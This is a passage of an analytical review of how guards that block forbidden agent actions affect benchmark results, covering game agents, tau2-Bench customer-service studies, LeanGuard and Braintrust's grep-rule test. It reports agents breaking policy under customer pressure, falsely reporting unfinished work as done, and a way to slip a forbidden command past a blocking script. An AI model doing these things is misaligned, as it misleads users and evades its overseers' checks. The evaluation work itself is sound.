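Penalties of this kind also affect the opponent's score. In Codenames, a player gives one-word clues to help a teammate find secret words on a board, and a clue that reveals a hidden word ends the game immediately. Illegal clues ended 339 of the 879 games in the final stage. Team In2AI's agent won 39 of its 69 games. Its own illegal clues ended 4 games and its opponents' ended 34, so opponents' mistakes may account for most of its wins. Giving those opponents a clue checker might have changed In2AI's win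 rate a lot without any change to In2AI.

As a rough test, *MINDGAMES* suggests reading the ranking as a measure of how well agents survive other agents' failures if more than about 30% of games contain an error and the typical failed game ends before half its expected length. The test is based on four games in a single competition, so it is best treated as a warning sign.

In the Chinese chess study, the share of games forfeited can be compared directly with the share won. A forfeit is a loss caused by invalid actions or by not giving any command.

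| Model | Won, board shown | Forfeited, board shown | Won, board hidden | Forfeited, board hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22.1% | 2.2% | 14.0% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 9.0% | 0.0% | 3.4% | 0.6% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 6.2% | 25.5% | 2.8% | 3.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 5.3% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.8% | 1.1% | 0.0% | 93.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 23.5% |

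Chai and colleagues remark that forfeits do not track strength in either direction. This is clearly right when the board is shown. Qwen 3.7 Max won more games than all but two of the models, yet forfeited a quarter of its games, while DeepSeek V3.2 never forfeited and almost never won. The remark fits less well when the board is hidden, because the four models that won most often also had the four lowest forfeit rates. A model must then keep track of the pieces itself, and one that loses track will both attempt illegal moves and play badly.

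Even the high forfeit rates with the board hidden need careful interpretation, because the instructions described the standard opening position while the first message showed the actual endgame. Of the moves that the environment rejected on the first turn, 70.5% would have been legal only from the standard opening, so many of the models' "illegal" moves were sensible answers to a misleading prompt.

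When an illegal move loses the game, code that prevents illegal moves can lead to more wins. In *AutoHarness*, Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026) cite a chess competition in which 78% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's losses came from illegal moves. For each of 145 text games, they had this model write a program that proposed moves and judged whether they were legal. The model used the errors the game returned to revise the program until the errors stopped or time ran out. In test runs, the finished programs had a legal-move rate of 100% in every game.

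During play, the checker inspects each move the small model chooses. If the move is illegal, the model gets a warning and must choose again. In 16 single-player games, this raised the average reward from 0.673 to 0.745, compared with 0.707 for the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. In 16 two-player games against that larger model, the small model with its checker won 56.3% of the time and lost 38.2%. It won 64.8% of its games against the same small model without a checker.

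Unlike the guard that Ademolu considered, the checker protects the model from a penalty that doesn't exist in Aftershock. It also gets another move from the model, whereas the guard would only have discarded one. If the checker only discarded illegal chess moves, the model would have no move to play.

Illegal moves were only part of the agents' problem. Lou and colleagues also tried a version in which the generated program chose every move itself, and the search that produced the program rewarded good results as well as legal moves. This version's average reward on the same single-player games was 0.870. It improved on the move checker by more than the checker had improved on the bare model, though the two designs differ in more than their objective.

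A designer can also let agents recover from fatal mistakes. *GameWorld* (Ouyang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 170 tasks in browser games, with a limit of 100 actions per task. An agent that loses all its lives restarts the game with its remaining actions and keeps credit for its best progress, so it loses time but can still complete the task. The environment also rejects actions outside the game's permitted controls. Even under these fairly lenient rules, the agents completed only 12.4% to 21.2% of the tasks.

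### Bad decisions that the environment carries out

The environment in the Chinese chess study checks whether a move is legal and, if it is, plays it, however bad it is. Models that could see the board were told to keep the attack forcing and warned that quiet moves usually throw away the win, but the environment doesn't enforce this advice.

In 81 of the positions, the defender was threatening checkmate on its next move. With the board shown, 23.8% of the games from these positions ended right after the model's first move, because that move was legal but did not stop the checkmate. Across all positions, models that began with the chess program's preferred move won 13.9% of their games, while models that began with another legal move won 0.8%. Some of this difference is probably because stronger models play the preferred move more often.

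An invalid-action rate doesn't count bad decisions that the environment accepts. In chess, a guard that rejected any legal move allowing immediate checkmate, and asked for another, could plausibly turn some losses into wins without changing the number of illegal moves. The rate also doesn't count a refund that a customer-service tool carries out against the company's rules.

*The Cognitive Bandwidth Bottleneck* (2025) counts invalid actions in a common way, by searching the environment's replies for its standard refusal, such as "Nothing happens" in ALFWorld. This method is simple and reproducible, but it can find only the actions that the environment refuses. If the environment started carrying out bad decisions that it used to refuse, the measured rate of invalid actions would fall even though the agent was doing more damage.

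Aftershock's checker has a different weakness. It counts both refused orders and those the engine carries out, but it gives a harmless refused order the same weight as an order that sends a crew to the wrong place.

### When a refusal is free

A refused decision is free if the results would be the same whether or not the agent had made it. This requires three conditions:

- The decision consumes no resources.
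- It doesn't displace a useful decision.
- The refusal teaches the agent nothing.

A refused attempt can still hurt the agent by using up resources or taking the place of another decision. It can also help if the agent learns something from the refusal, and a guard that blocks the attempt may remove that benefit too. If all three conditions hold, the refusal leaves the world's state, the agent's opportunities to act, and the information it reads on its next turn the same as if it had never made the attempt, so the rest of the run can differ only by chance.

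An illegal move in Untangle uses one of 15 actions, so it is harmless only if the model would have had an action left over. In ALFWorld, a failed command can return "Nothing happens", which gives the model a little information. *RewardFlow* leaves this reply out of its map of the game's states because the same words can follow failed commands in unrelated situations.

Aftershock clearly meets the condition on resources, because a refused repair takes no crew and no fuel.

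### The decisions lost to empty pools

Displaced decisions are harder to judge. Time in Aftershock passes whether or not an agent does anything useful, and missions have deadlines. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* suggests representing inaction in time-critical tasks as an action, "no-action", so that an agent can consider what happens if it waits. An Aftershock agent whose only order in a tick is refused has in effect taken this action without meaning to.

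The strongest sign that this can matter comes from the five small models that worked without the auction. Ademolu reports that they "burned ~160 decisions" racing each other for resource pools that were already empty. They saved 27.6 fewer lives per run than the society with the auction. Citing the run records, Ademolu attributes the difference to the lost decisions, because the auction settled such conflicts before the agents acted.

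The refused requests consumed no ambulances or crews, so they met the condition on resources. But an agent that asks for an ambulance another agent has just taken could have asked for something still available. If agents waste enough requests this way, patients wait longer and missions miss their deadlines.

Ademolu describes the comparison as the same five models with and without the auction, but the society also had an incident commander running on a more capable model, so some of the 27.6 extra lives may be due to the commander. The auction could also have saved lives by sending ambulances to the most urgent incidents, even if no agent had wasted a decision.

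The log also doesn't record whether the 160 decisions were lost in one run or over the whole test. A run of the six-agent society takes about 240 model calls, so five agents working at the same rate would make about 200. If each call produced one decision, losing 160 in a single run would mean losing about 80% of the agents' decisions. Spread over five runs, the loss would average 32 decisions per run, or about 16%.

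Impossible repairs seem to have displaced much less, since the number of lives saved barely changed when a stronger model almost stopped ordering them. A refused decision can therefore have little effect on one agent's results and do serious harm to another's in the same simulator, depending on what else the agent could have done with its turn.

A guard in front of the engine would not have recovered the 160 decisions, because the agent would already have used its turn by the time the guard blocked its request to an empty pool. The conformance rate might have risen if the rulebook covered such requests, but the patients would have waited just as long. To save the turn, the system has to show the agent that the pool is empty before it decides, settle the conflict as the auction does, or let the agent decide again in the same tick.

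### What the agent learns from a refusal

By design, Aftershock fails the condition on learning, because the agent reads the reason for each refusal on its next turn. Ademolu found that small models tend to invent names for things that don't exist and to repeat invalid actions. Checking their decisions in the engine and giving them a short memory of recent rejections "fixed far more than extra prompting ever did". Ademolu gives no figures for this, but if the claim is right, we can't assume that the agents would behave the same way without the rejections.

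Some models learn much more from a rejection than others. In the Chinese chess study, the strongest models recovered from at least 88% of their rejected commands, while the two weakest recovered from fewer than 5% when the board was hidden. Aftershock's infrastructure agent resembles the weaker models in at least one respect, because it habitually resubmitted decisions that the engine had just rejected. The engine's reasons for rejecting them may therefore have had little effect on the agent, which would make a guard that hid those reasons less risky. But the log doesn't show how many more bad orders the agent would have issued without them.

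Suppose an infrastructure agent orders a repair in a district where the roads are open, and a guard drops the order without telling the agent. The agent may order the same repair again, which the guard will also drop, and the city stays as it was. But the agent may also assume that a crew is on its way. If a road in that district later becomes blocked, the agent might wait for a crew that nobody sent, and an ambulance could arrive too late.

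Whether the guard is outcome-neutral thus depends on what it does after blocking the order.

| What the guard does with an impossible repair | What the agent reads on its next turn | Could this change the city? |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks it and passes on the reason the engine would have given | The same as without the guard | No, apart from chance |
| Blocks it silently | Nothing about the refused repair | Yes, if the agent would have acted on the reason |
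| Blocks it and asks for another order in the same tick | The result of the new order | Yes, if the new order does something |

Ademolu's claim that the world would have played out identically is safe for a guard that passes on the engine's reason. For a silent guard, the claim is a reasonable guess because the agent tends to repeat rejected orders, but it needs a test. A developer could run both kinds of guard on the same seeds and compare the orders the agent issues after its first blocked repair. A third kind of guard, which asks for another order, is closer to the move checkers of Lou and colleagues. It requires an extra model call each time, but it is the only one of the three that gives the agent a chance to use the tick productively.

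## When does blocking forbidden actions improve results?

A guard that blocks a bad decision changes what happens if the environment would otherwise have carried the decision out. In 2026, three groups of researchers tested whether such guards also improve results, all using the customer-service benchmark *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025).

In the benchmark, an agent works for an online shop, an airline or a phone company, and a second language model plays the customer. The agent's prompt includes a policy document, and its tools give it access to the company's database. The airline's database has 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. Six of the airline's tools only read the database, and six write to it, for instance by cancelling a reservation. The benchmark has 50 tasks for the airline, 115 for the shop and 114 for the phone company. The phone company's customers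 also have tools, such as a switch for airplane mode on a simulated phone, and the agent has to talk them through the repair.

For the shop and the airline, the grader checks the final database and whether the agent gave the customer the necessary information. For the phone company, it checks conditions such as whether the phone has service again. An attempt that changed nothing doesn't in itself lower the agent's score, so a guard can't raise the success rate just by hiding attempts, which is how the guard in Aftershock would have raised the conformance rate.

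The success rate is still a noisy measure. Barres and colleagues checked 100 airline conversations and found that the simulated customer made errors in 47 of them, including 13 where the errors made the task impossible. The answer keys can also be wrong. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a results page for the benchmark's predecessor, lists known problems in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, such as incorrect answers or descriptions that contradict the policy.

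### Tools that refuse and tools that obey

*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of tool. A policy-permissive tool carries out any well-formed call, even one that the company's policy forbids. A self-enforcing tool checks the policy's conditions itself and returns an error if the call violates them.

The airline's cancellation tool is policy-permissive. The policy allows a cancellation only under certain conditions, such as a business-class ticket or a booking made within the last 24 hours, but the tool may check only that the reservation exists before marking it as cancelled. The shop's cancellation tool is self-enforcing. It cancels an order only if the order is still pending and the customer's reason is one the policy accepts.

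The difference comes from where the benchmark's designers put the rules. They deliberately left many of the airline's rules in the policy document, so the agent has to apply them. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) notes that this document contains two warnings that the booking system doesn't check the cancellation rules. For the shop, the designers also put many of the rules in the tools' code.

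A tool can enforce one rule but allow violations of another. The shop's policy requires the agent to get an explicit "yes" from the customer before making any change to the database. A tool that receives only an order number and a reason can't check whether the customer said yes, because the answer is in the conversation.

Violations on permissive tools are hard to notice because the tool reports success and the agent tells the customer that everything is done, even though the database is wrong. Reddy and colleagues found that 78% of a cheap agent's failures on the airline tasks ended with a wrong database and no error from any tool.

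### A guard for the airline

Reddy and colleagues put four guards, which they call gates, between the agent and the airline's tools. Each is a short piece of ordinary code that reads the database and compares a proposed write with one rule. If the write breaks the rule, the guard stops it and returns a reason, and the agent can try something else. The guards block:

- cancellations that the policy doesn't allow
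- baggage changes with the wrong price, or that remove bags against the policy
- changes to the number of passengers
- writes to records that the agent hasn't yet read

The agent was gpt-4o-mini, a weak model by 2026 standards, and gpt-4.1 played the customer. The tasks came from a corrected version of the airline set. With five runs of each task, the agent succeeded in 74 of 250 runs (29.6%) without the guards and 105 of 250 (42.0%) with them. The gain was 12.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 21.2).

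Because five runs per task is a small sample, Reddy and colleagues repeated the comparison with 15 new seeds. Success rose from 30.8% to 43.1%, almost exactly the same gain as before, which makes luck in the original runs an unlikely explanation. But the replication used the same 50 tasks, and the researchers had written the guards from the policy those tasks test, so it can't show how well the guards would work on new requests.

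The guards also made the agent more consistent. It succeeded in all five runs on an estimated 26% of tasks with them, compared with 8% without them. This matters to an airline because the agent handles each customer's request only once.

Before grading, Reddy and colleagues delete the blocked calls from the record. The grader replays the recorded calls in a fresh copy of the airline that has no guards, so a blocked cancellation would go through if it stayed in the record. Deleting it keeps the replayed database the same as the one the agent left behind. The same deletion would have inflated a conformance rate, a mistake that Ademolu avoided.

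### Where the gain came from

If the guards caused the gain, it should appear mainly on tasks where they blocked something. At least one guard fired on 26 of the 50 tasks.

| Tasks | Success without guards | Success with guards | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 where a guard fired | 13.8% | 33.1% | +19.2 (+6.9 to +33.1) |
| 24 where no guard fired | 46.7% | 51.7% | +5.0 (−5.0 to +14.2) |

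The first group accounts for 25 of the 31 extra successes. The 5-point rise on the other tasks is probably due to chance. Its interval includes zero, the guard blocked nothing, and the guarded and unguarded agents had the same tools and instructions.

Reddy and colleagues summarise this in a formula:

Δ ≈ *p* × *d*

Here Δ is the guard's effect on overall success, *p* is the share of cases in which it fires, and *d* is its average effect in those cases. For the airline tasks, *p* is 26/50, or 0.52, and *d* is 19.2 points, so Δ is about 10 points. The remaining 2.4 points of the measured gain come from tasks where no guard fired and count as noise under the formula.

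A guard can therefore fail to improve results because it rarely fires or because firing does no good. The guard that Ademolu considered would have fired often, but *d*, measured in lives saved, would have been zero or close to it. Counting how often a guard fires measures only *p*.

The formula also explains how the choice of tasks can exaggerate a guard's value. The same guards raised success by 30 points on eight tasks selected because they involve many of the violations the guards target. That figure could be useful to a company whose customers often ask for forbidden cancellations, but it overstates the benefit on the whole benchmark.

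When a guard blocks an action, the agent doesn't always go on to complete the task. In one task, the agent kept running into the same refusal, so it failed all five runs. In another, the customer gives false information to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. The agents with guards succeeded in all 16 runs, while the versions without guards succeeded in at most one of 16. The guard reads the facts from the database, so the customer's false claims don't affect it.

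### Correct blocks and useful blocks

Reddy and colleagues also compared every blocked call with the benchmark's reference solution. They counted a block as correct if the reference solution doesn't include that call. The guard's precision is the share of its blocks that are correct. In a separate test, they started with five guards, the original four plus one for basic-economy tickets, and removed one at a time.

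| Guard | Calls blocked | Precision | Change in success when removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden cancellations | 161 | 100% | −2 points |
| Writes to unread records | 90 | 78% | +3 points |
| Baggage changes | 42 | 5% | +3 points |
| Basic-economy tickets | 18 | 83% | +6 points |
| Number of passengers | 9 | 100% | +4 points |

The researchers conclude that the cancellation guard accounts for almost all of the gain. It blocked the most calls, made no mistakes, and was the only guard whose removal lowered success. I am less confident about "almost all", because removing the guard lowered success by only 2 points, compared with a total gain of 12, and the table gives no confidence intervals for the changes. The evidence better supports the weaker claim that none of the other guards showed a benefit of its own.

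Of the baggage guard's 42 blocks, 40 stopped changes the customer should have received. A dashboard showing "42 violations prevented" would have counted those 40 mistakes as successes.

The passenger guard was never wrong, yet success went up when the researchers removed it. The guard blocked only nine calls, so the increase could easily be due to chance. But even a correct block may not improve the result, because the agent still has to find an allowed way to help the customer or explain why there isn't one.

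### The same idea where the tools already refuse

Reddy and colleagues also tried guards in the shop, where the tools already reject many forbidden calls. This is the closest experimental test of the guard Ademolu almost built, since both guards block decisions that the program behind them would have rejected anyway.

On eight shop tasks, the agent succeeded in 40 of 64 runs without the guards (62.5%) and in 37 of 64 with them (57.8%). The confidence interval for the difference includes zero. A programming error explains much of the drop. After a refusal, the agent sometimes corrected its call, but the guard blocked the new version even though the tool would have accepted it.

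The result fits Ademolu's reasoning that such a guard wouldn't improve outcomes, but it is weak evidence for an effect of exactly zero. With 64 runs in each group, chance could easily produce a difference of 10 points in either direction. The experiment measured only task success, so it didn't test the other half of Ademolu's prediction, that the rule-following score would rise.

The programming error shows why a redundant guard is unlikely to help. If the guard is stricter than the tool, it blocks calls that should go through, as the hypothetical Aftershock guard would with its outdated list of blocked roads. Otherwise, it stops only calls that the tool would refuse anyway. Either way, the company has to keep two versions of every rule up to date.

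Another control used the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests how well models call software tools. A guard checked whether each call used a tool that existed. It blocked nothing in 200 test cases, so the drop in success from 52.5% without the guard to 51.0% with it must come from variation between runs.

### Agents that rarely break the rules

Even with permissive tools, a guard helps only if the agent attempts violations. Zhang and colleagues tested this by giving the same airline guard to two Qwen models, Qwen3-235B (235 billion parameters) and the newer but much smaller Qwen3.6-35B.

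Qwen3-235B wrote the guard's rules in response to a single request to convert the policy document into rules. It produced 16 rules for the six write tools, and the smaller model's guard used the same ones. When a call broke a rule, the guard returned an error message that named the rule and gave the reason.

| Agent | Success without guard | Success with guard | Change (95% interval) | Unguarded episodes with a catchable violation |
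|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 0.39 | 0.54 | +0.15 (+0.04 to +0.26) | 24% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0.730 | 0.755 | +0.025 (−0.045 to +0.100) | 3.5% |

An episode is one complete conversation about a task. For the last column, the researchers ran the writes from each unguarded episode through the rules and counted the episode as catchable if the guard would have stopped at least one of those writes. This doesn't require new conversations, because the agent's calls are already recorded.

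The share of catchable episodes also limits how much a guard can improve results. Only 7 of the 35B model's 200 unguarded episodes were catchable. Even if all 7 had failed and the guard had fixed them all, the success rate would have risen by only 3.5 points. The larger model had 24 catchable episodes out of 100, all of which ended with a wrong database, so a guard could have added up to 24 points.

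The 35B model still made at least one wrong or unnecessary write in 57 of its 200 unguarded episodes. In 38 of these, only the details were wrong, such as the flight or payment method on a change that the policy allowed. A rule about who may change a booking doesn't block such errors, because it doesn't specify which flight the customer wanted.

Zhang and colleagues used the same check to decide whether to run another experiment. They had decided in advance to test a model with the guard only if at least 15% of its unguarded episodes were catchable. Only 3% were catchable for Qwen3.5-9B, a still smaller model, so they didn't test it with the guard. Setting the threshold beforehand kept them from running the test anyway and reporting a gain that was due to chance.

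The right threshold depends on how much harm a violation does. A 3% share leaves little room to improve average success, but an airline might still want to stop that 3% if each case were an expensive refund. The 15% figure is a practical choice about which experiments to run, and another developer could reasonably choose a different one.

A developer also can't guess the catchable share from a model's size. The share was 24% both for Qwen3-235B and in the benchmark's published conversations with gpt-4.1-mini, but about 3% for the two smaller Qwen models. The study covers only these four models, which also differ in age and training, so it can't show whether size, age or training matters most.

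This guard had almost nothing to block in the other parts of the benchmark. In the published shop conversations, no model repeated a once-only operation on the same order, because the tools don't allow it. In the phone company's tasks, Qwen3-235B made writes outside the reference solution in 54% of episodes, but the policy's conditions allowed all of them. Often the agent had switched on roaming without being asked. This is a failure, but a guard that checks only whether an action is permitted would not block it.

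The guard's rules could also block correct actions. The final set blocked none of the 49 writes in the reference solutions for these tasks. But when the researchers generated a new set from the same document, using an earlier version of the rule format, it blocked 10. A guard written by a model therefore needs its own tests before anyone uses it with customers.

### Does the block help, or the explanation?

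Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that some of their gain may come from the explanations that their guards return rather than from the blocks. Zhang and colleagues tried to separate the two effects with further versions of Qwen3-235B's airline tasks.

In one version, the system added a short account of what the policy allowed, worked out from the database, whenever the agent looked up or changed a record. It blocked nothing. In another, a forbidden write produced a warning, which the agent could override by sending the same call again.

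| Version | Success | Episodes with a wrong or extra write | Rule-breaking writes carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 0.39 | 54% | 26 |
| Policy facts shown, nothing blocked | 0.52 | 38% | 4 |
| Warning that the agent can override | 0.49 | 44% | 8 |
| Guard that refuses | 0.54 | 35% | 0 |

The last three success rates are too close to distinguish in this experiment. Showing the facts produced most of the gain without blocking anything, so the refusals may have added little to average success. But they did reduce rule-breaking writes, which fell to zero only with the strict guard.

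When the agent could override a warning, it sometimes gave in to the customer. In one conversation, it noted that the reservation didn't meet the cancellation policy, then cancelled it "as a goodwill gesture" because the customer said a colleague had promised the cancellation. A company that can't accept such exceptions needs to block the action, even if a warning alone gives a similar success rate.

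How quickly the agent learns about a refusal also matters to the customer. Zhang and colleagues found this in a separate test environment of their own, where an agent carries out the steps of a purchasing project. Their guard refused 86 attempts by Qwen3.6-35B to record a step as done, but notified the agent only on the next turn. In 70 of these cases, the agent's reply read as though it had completed the work. When the guard notified the agent in the same turn, none of 89 refusals led to such a reply.

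The success rate was the same with both kinds of notice because it was based on which steps the agent had carried out, and the false reports didn't change those steps. The guard protected the records, but a user who is told that an order has gone through when it hasn't still gets a bad result.

### Calls stopped and harm prevented

The largest of the three experiments shows most clearly why a guard shouldn't be judged by how much it blocks. In *LeanGuard*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) wrote policies for the shop, the airline and the phone company in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. Their guard checks each proposed call against 45 rules. Some concern the current database, others earlier events, such as whether the agent has identified the customer.

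Five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, each did 278 tasks once under each of three conditions: no guard, a guard that reported only that it hadn't carried out the call, and a guard that also identified the broken rule and gave a hint. Each condition had 1,390 episodes.

The two guarded versions blocked 1,702 calls, 983 with bare denials and 719 with feedback. The researchers also replayed the unguarded episodes through the rules and found at least 33 forbidden calls that had run and changed the database, in 28 of the 1,390 episodes.

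The 1,702 stopped calls cover two versions, an average of about 850 per version, compared with 33 known harmful calls without the guard. Sankar and colleagues also sorted the stopped calls by what would have corrected them.

| What the stopped call needed | Calls |
|---|---|
| One of the agent's own tools, usually in place of a tool on the customer's phone | 534 |
| An earlier step, such as identifying the customer | 298 |
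| Different details, such as another payment method | 252 |
| Nothing, because the agent had already done the action | 191 |
| The customer's approval | 185 |
| Nothing, because the policy doesn't allow the action | 153 |
| Arguments in the correct format | 17 |
| A fix to the software connecting the guard to the benchmark | 72 |

The biggest group is calls to tools the agent wasn't permitted to use. Most came from phone-company agents trying to operate the customer's phone directly. In the unguarded replay, 312 calls were invalid in this or a similar way, and none changed the database. Blocking them therefore prevented no harm of that kind, just as blocking impossible repairs would have prevented none in Aftershock.

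Repeated attempts also inflate the total, so the same guard looks more useful when an agent retries more often. With bare denials, the 983 stopped calls represented only 620 different actions because agents often retried the same one. If an agent requests a forbidden refund five times, the guard stops five calls but prevents at most one refund.

Some of LeanGuard's rules were also stricter than the benchmark's policy. It blocked 164 calls solely because of two of these stricter rules, so the policy may have allowed some or all of those calls.

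The figure of 33, by contrast, is probably too low, because the replay couldn't check whether customers had agreed to changes. In the guarded versions, 338 of the stopped calls were writes without the customer's confirmation, and some writes in the unguarded episodes may also have lacked confirmation. Dividing 33 by 850 doesn't show that about 4% of blocks prevent harm. To work out the real share, a developer would have to know what each stopped call would have done, including whether the agent would soon have asked for approval anyway.

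### Why the violation rate was zero

With LeanGuard in place, none of the calls its policy denies went through. Sankar and colleagues say this result holds "by construction". They define a violation as a call the Lean rules deny, and the guard passes on only the calls those rules allow. Checking the completed calls against the same rules must therefore find no violations, as long as the software works as intended.

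If the researchers had left out the rule on refunds, the agent could make forbidden refunds and the measured violation rate would still be zero. The computer-checked proof guarantees that the guard applies its formal rules correctly, but not that those rules match the policy document or that the guard receives accurate information about the customer.

The comparison with other guards has the same problem. LeanGuard was certain to come first because its own rules determined which calls counted as forbidden. By those rules, forbidden calls took effect in 2.0% of episodes with no guard, 1.6% with a guard called ToolSafe and 2.6% with one called Progent. Neither guard's rate differs significantly from the unguarded rate.

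As a more independent measure, a language model read the conversations and found a policy violation in 9.7% of episodes without the guard, 5.6% with bare denials and 6.5% with feedback. The model sometimes missed facts the guard had, such as that a customer was abroad and could have roaming switched on. It was also one of the five models tested, so it judged some of its own conversations. Its figures are rough, but unlike the zero, they could have been unfavorable to LeanGuard.

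### What a refusal costs

LeanGuard didn't raise task success overall. With bare denials, success fell by 3.8 points, a statistically significant drop (*p* = 0.007). With feedback, it fell by 1.8 points, which could be due to chance (*p* = 0.21).

| Company | No guard | Bare denials | Denials with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | 73.9% | 65.3% | 66.0% |
| Airline | 68.8% | 68.0% | 71.2% |
| Phone company | 73.3% | 73.0% | 75.8% |
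| All tasks | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |

Almost all of the harm came from the shop, where Reddy and colleagues had also found no benefit. LeanGuard adds to the shop's own checks, for instance by requiring proof that the customer confirmed. But when tools already catch many of the damaging calls, a guard has fewer bad results to prevent and can still stop useful work. One of the rules that were stricter than the benchmark let the agent modify each order only once, and it contributed to 158 of the stopped calls.

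The airline results differ greatly from the 12-point gain that Reddy and colleagues measured, probably because these agents rarely committed violations that a guard could catch. Across all three companies, only 2% of unguarded episodes contained a known forbidden change. Even if the guard had turned all of them into successes, the success rate would have risen by at most 2 points, and unnecessary or badly handled refusals could easily cancel out that gain.

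Agents seldom recovered after the guard denied an action. After denials without feedback, they later met the missing requirement and completed 34 of 620 denied actions (5.5%). With feedback, they completed 48 of 526 (9.1%). Feedback also reduced repeated calls. Task success differed by 2 points between the two guarded versions, which could be due to chance.

Some of the drop in score caused by blocking may be acceptable. If an agent changes an order without asking, but happens to make the change the customer wanted, the final database is right and the benchmark counts a success. A guard that blocks the change turns this into a failure unless the agent then asks for permission. Even with the lower score, a company might well prefer an agent that never changes orders without consent.

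Checking the final database also misses privacy violations that only involve reading data. The shop's policy forbids the agent to help one customer with another customer's account. If the agent looks up a stranger's order, it may reveal their address or what they bought, but nothing in the database changes. The lookup wouldn't count among the 33 forbidden changes, and blocking it wouldn't improve the final database. LeanGuard blocked 268 calls that concerned records the customer didn't own. Blocking any call that would have returned someone else's data was an improvement, but only a measure of what the agent reads and discloses could have recorded it.

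## Should a blocked attempt still count against the agent?

When a guard blocks forbidden decisions, a developer can score the agent's obedience with either of two rates. The attempted violation rate is the share of runs in which the agent issues at least one forbidden decision, whether or not anything stops it. The executed violation rate is the share of runs in which at least one forbidden decision takes effect. The executed rate can't exceed the attempted rate, because every violation that takes effect begins as an attempt.

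The attempted rate measures what the agent tends to do with a given set of instructions and tools, while the executed rate measures the agent and its guard together. With a perfect guard, *E* is zero whether the agent is careful or reckless.

Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, measured attempted and completed violations in a simulated bank with a limit of $1,000 per transfer. One version of the bank blocked forbidden transfers and another carried them out. On requests that needed some arithmetic, Llama 3.1 attempted a forbidden transfer in 82% of cases in the blocking bank and completed one in 41% of cases in the permissive bank. The researchers take this gap as evidence that guards can hide what an agent tries to do. Their definitions of attempted and completed violations are more useful than the gap. The permissive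 bank was supposed to let every violation through, and the model received the same information in both banks, so the two rates should have been about equal. It isn't clear why the completion rate was only half the attempt rate.

Both rates count runs, because retries inflate a count of requests. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, gave coding agents tasks that gave them a reason to send forbidden requests to a mock web service. The agents tried in 5 of 90 runs behind a gate that refused such requests, and the gate refused 11 requests. Seven of the 11 came from a single run in which the agent kept trying. Without the gate, that agent's first request might have succeeded, and it might have sent only one. Runs with and without a guard are comparable up to the first forbidden request, but after that the agents are in different situations.

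### A rule against searching

The choice between the two rates can change a score a lot. In August 2026 Braintrust, which sells tools for evaluating AI systems, tested whether a coding agent would obey a rule about how to find code. Braintrust's *Behavior scoring vs output scoring for coding agents* (2026) describes 30 tasks. In each one, Claude Code, running the model Claude Sonnet 4.5, had to find and fix a real bug in the web framework Django from a written report. The prompt told it to find code only with a vector search tool, which looks for passages similar to a query, and never with ordinary search commands such as grep, which Claude Code uses by default.

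One version of the agent had only the prompt. In another, Braintrust also removed the built-in search tools, but the agent could still run grep from the command line. The version called lockdown added a script that inspected every command and rejected any that contained a search program. Braintrust then ran two scorers on the transcripts, a short program that looked for search commands and a language model judge.

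On the first run, the program gave lockdown 100% adherence, but the judge gave it 53% because it counted blocked commands as violations. Braintrust then removed those commands from the judge's input and told it not to count blocked calls. The judge's score rose to 100%, although the agent hadn't changed.

Braintrust acknowledges that the 100% is guaranteed by construction. The script blocks the commands that the scorer counts, so any agent would get the same score, even one that tried grep at every step. Dhuri's gated runs have an executed rate of zero for the same reason, as do the runs that Sankar and colleagues guarded with LeanGuard.

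Even a grep that gets past the script might not lower the score. Braintrust warns that an agent could get one through by naming the approved search tool in the same command. Braintrust's published scorer checks only the first word of each stage of a command, so it would miss a grep that followed the approved tool after a semicolon, and adherence would still be 100%.

The number of attempts is more informative. The lockdown agent tried to run a search command on 9 of the 30 tasks (30%, 95% confidence interval 17% to 48%). With the prompt alone, the agent broke the rule on 7 of 30 (23%). The script blocked the commands, but there is no sign that it made the agent more likely to follow the rule.

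Nine attempts in 30 tasks would give an adherence score of 70%, so the judge's original 53% probably included other mistakes. Some of the nine may not be violations either, because the script blocks some uses of grep that the rule allows, such as filtering the text of a file the agent has already found.

The agent's fixes passed the tests on 77% of tasks with the prompt alone, 70% with lockdown and 87% with no rule. With only 30 tasks, each figure has an interval about 30 points wide, so the experiment can't show whether the rule leads to fewer successful fixes. But an agent can break the rule and still succeed. On one task, the agent used vector search 26 times, also ran forbidden greps, and fixed the bug.

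### Two scorers with the same mistake

Braintrust used two scorers, a program and a judge, so that each could check the other. An early version of the program flagged 9 runs as violations. The judge agreed with the program on 93% of runs, but someone read the transcripts and found that 7 of the 9 flags were false. In five of the falsely flagged runs, the agent had used grep to pick out the pass and fail lines from its own test output. In another, it had searched inside a file it had already opened, and in the last, it had listed the search tool's cache.

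The program flagged any command that contained grep, find or ls. The judge's instructions were hardly more precise, and the judge made the same mistake in five of the seven false cases. Agreement between two scorers shows that they apply a rule the same way. If both treat every grep as a forbidden search, they can agree perfectly and be wrong each time the agent uses grep to filter a test log.

Braintrust then wrote down how to treat the borderline cases, and the scorers agreed on 89 of 90 runs. The judge was wrong on the other run. As Braintrust points out, this agreement doesn't show that the rule is right.

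Braintrust has a commercial interest in concluding that developers should score behaviour as well as results, and its post ends with an invitation to sign up for its product. But it published its scorers' code and their mistakes, so readers can check the argument. The points about construction and shared definitions follow from how the scorers work and don't depend on the small sample.

### What attempts predict

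If a guard stops every violation, reducing the number of attempts changes no outcome. There are still good reasons to count them.

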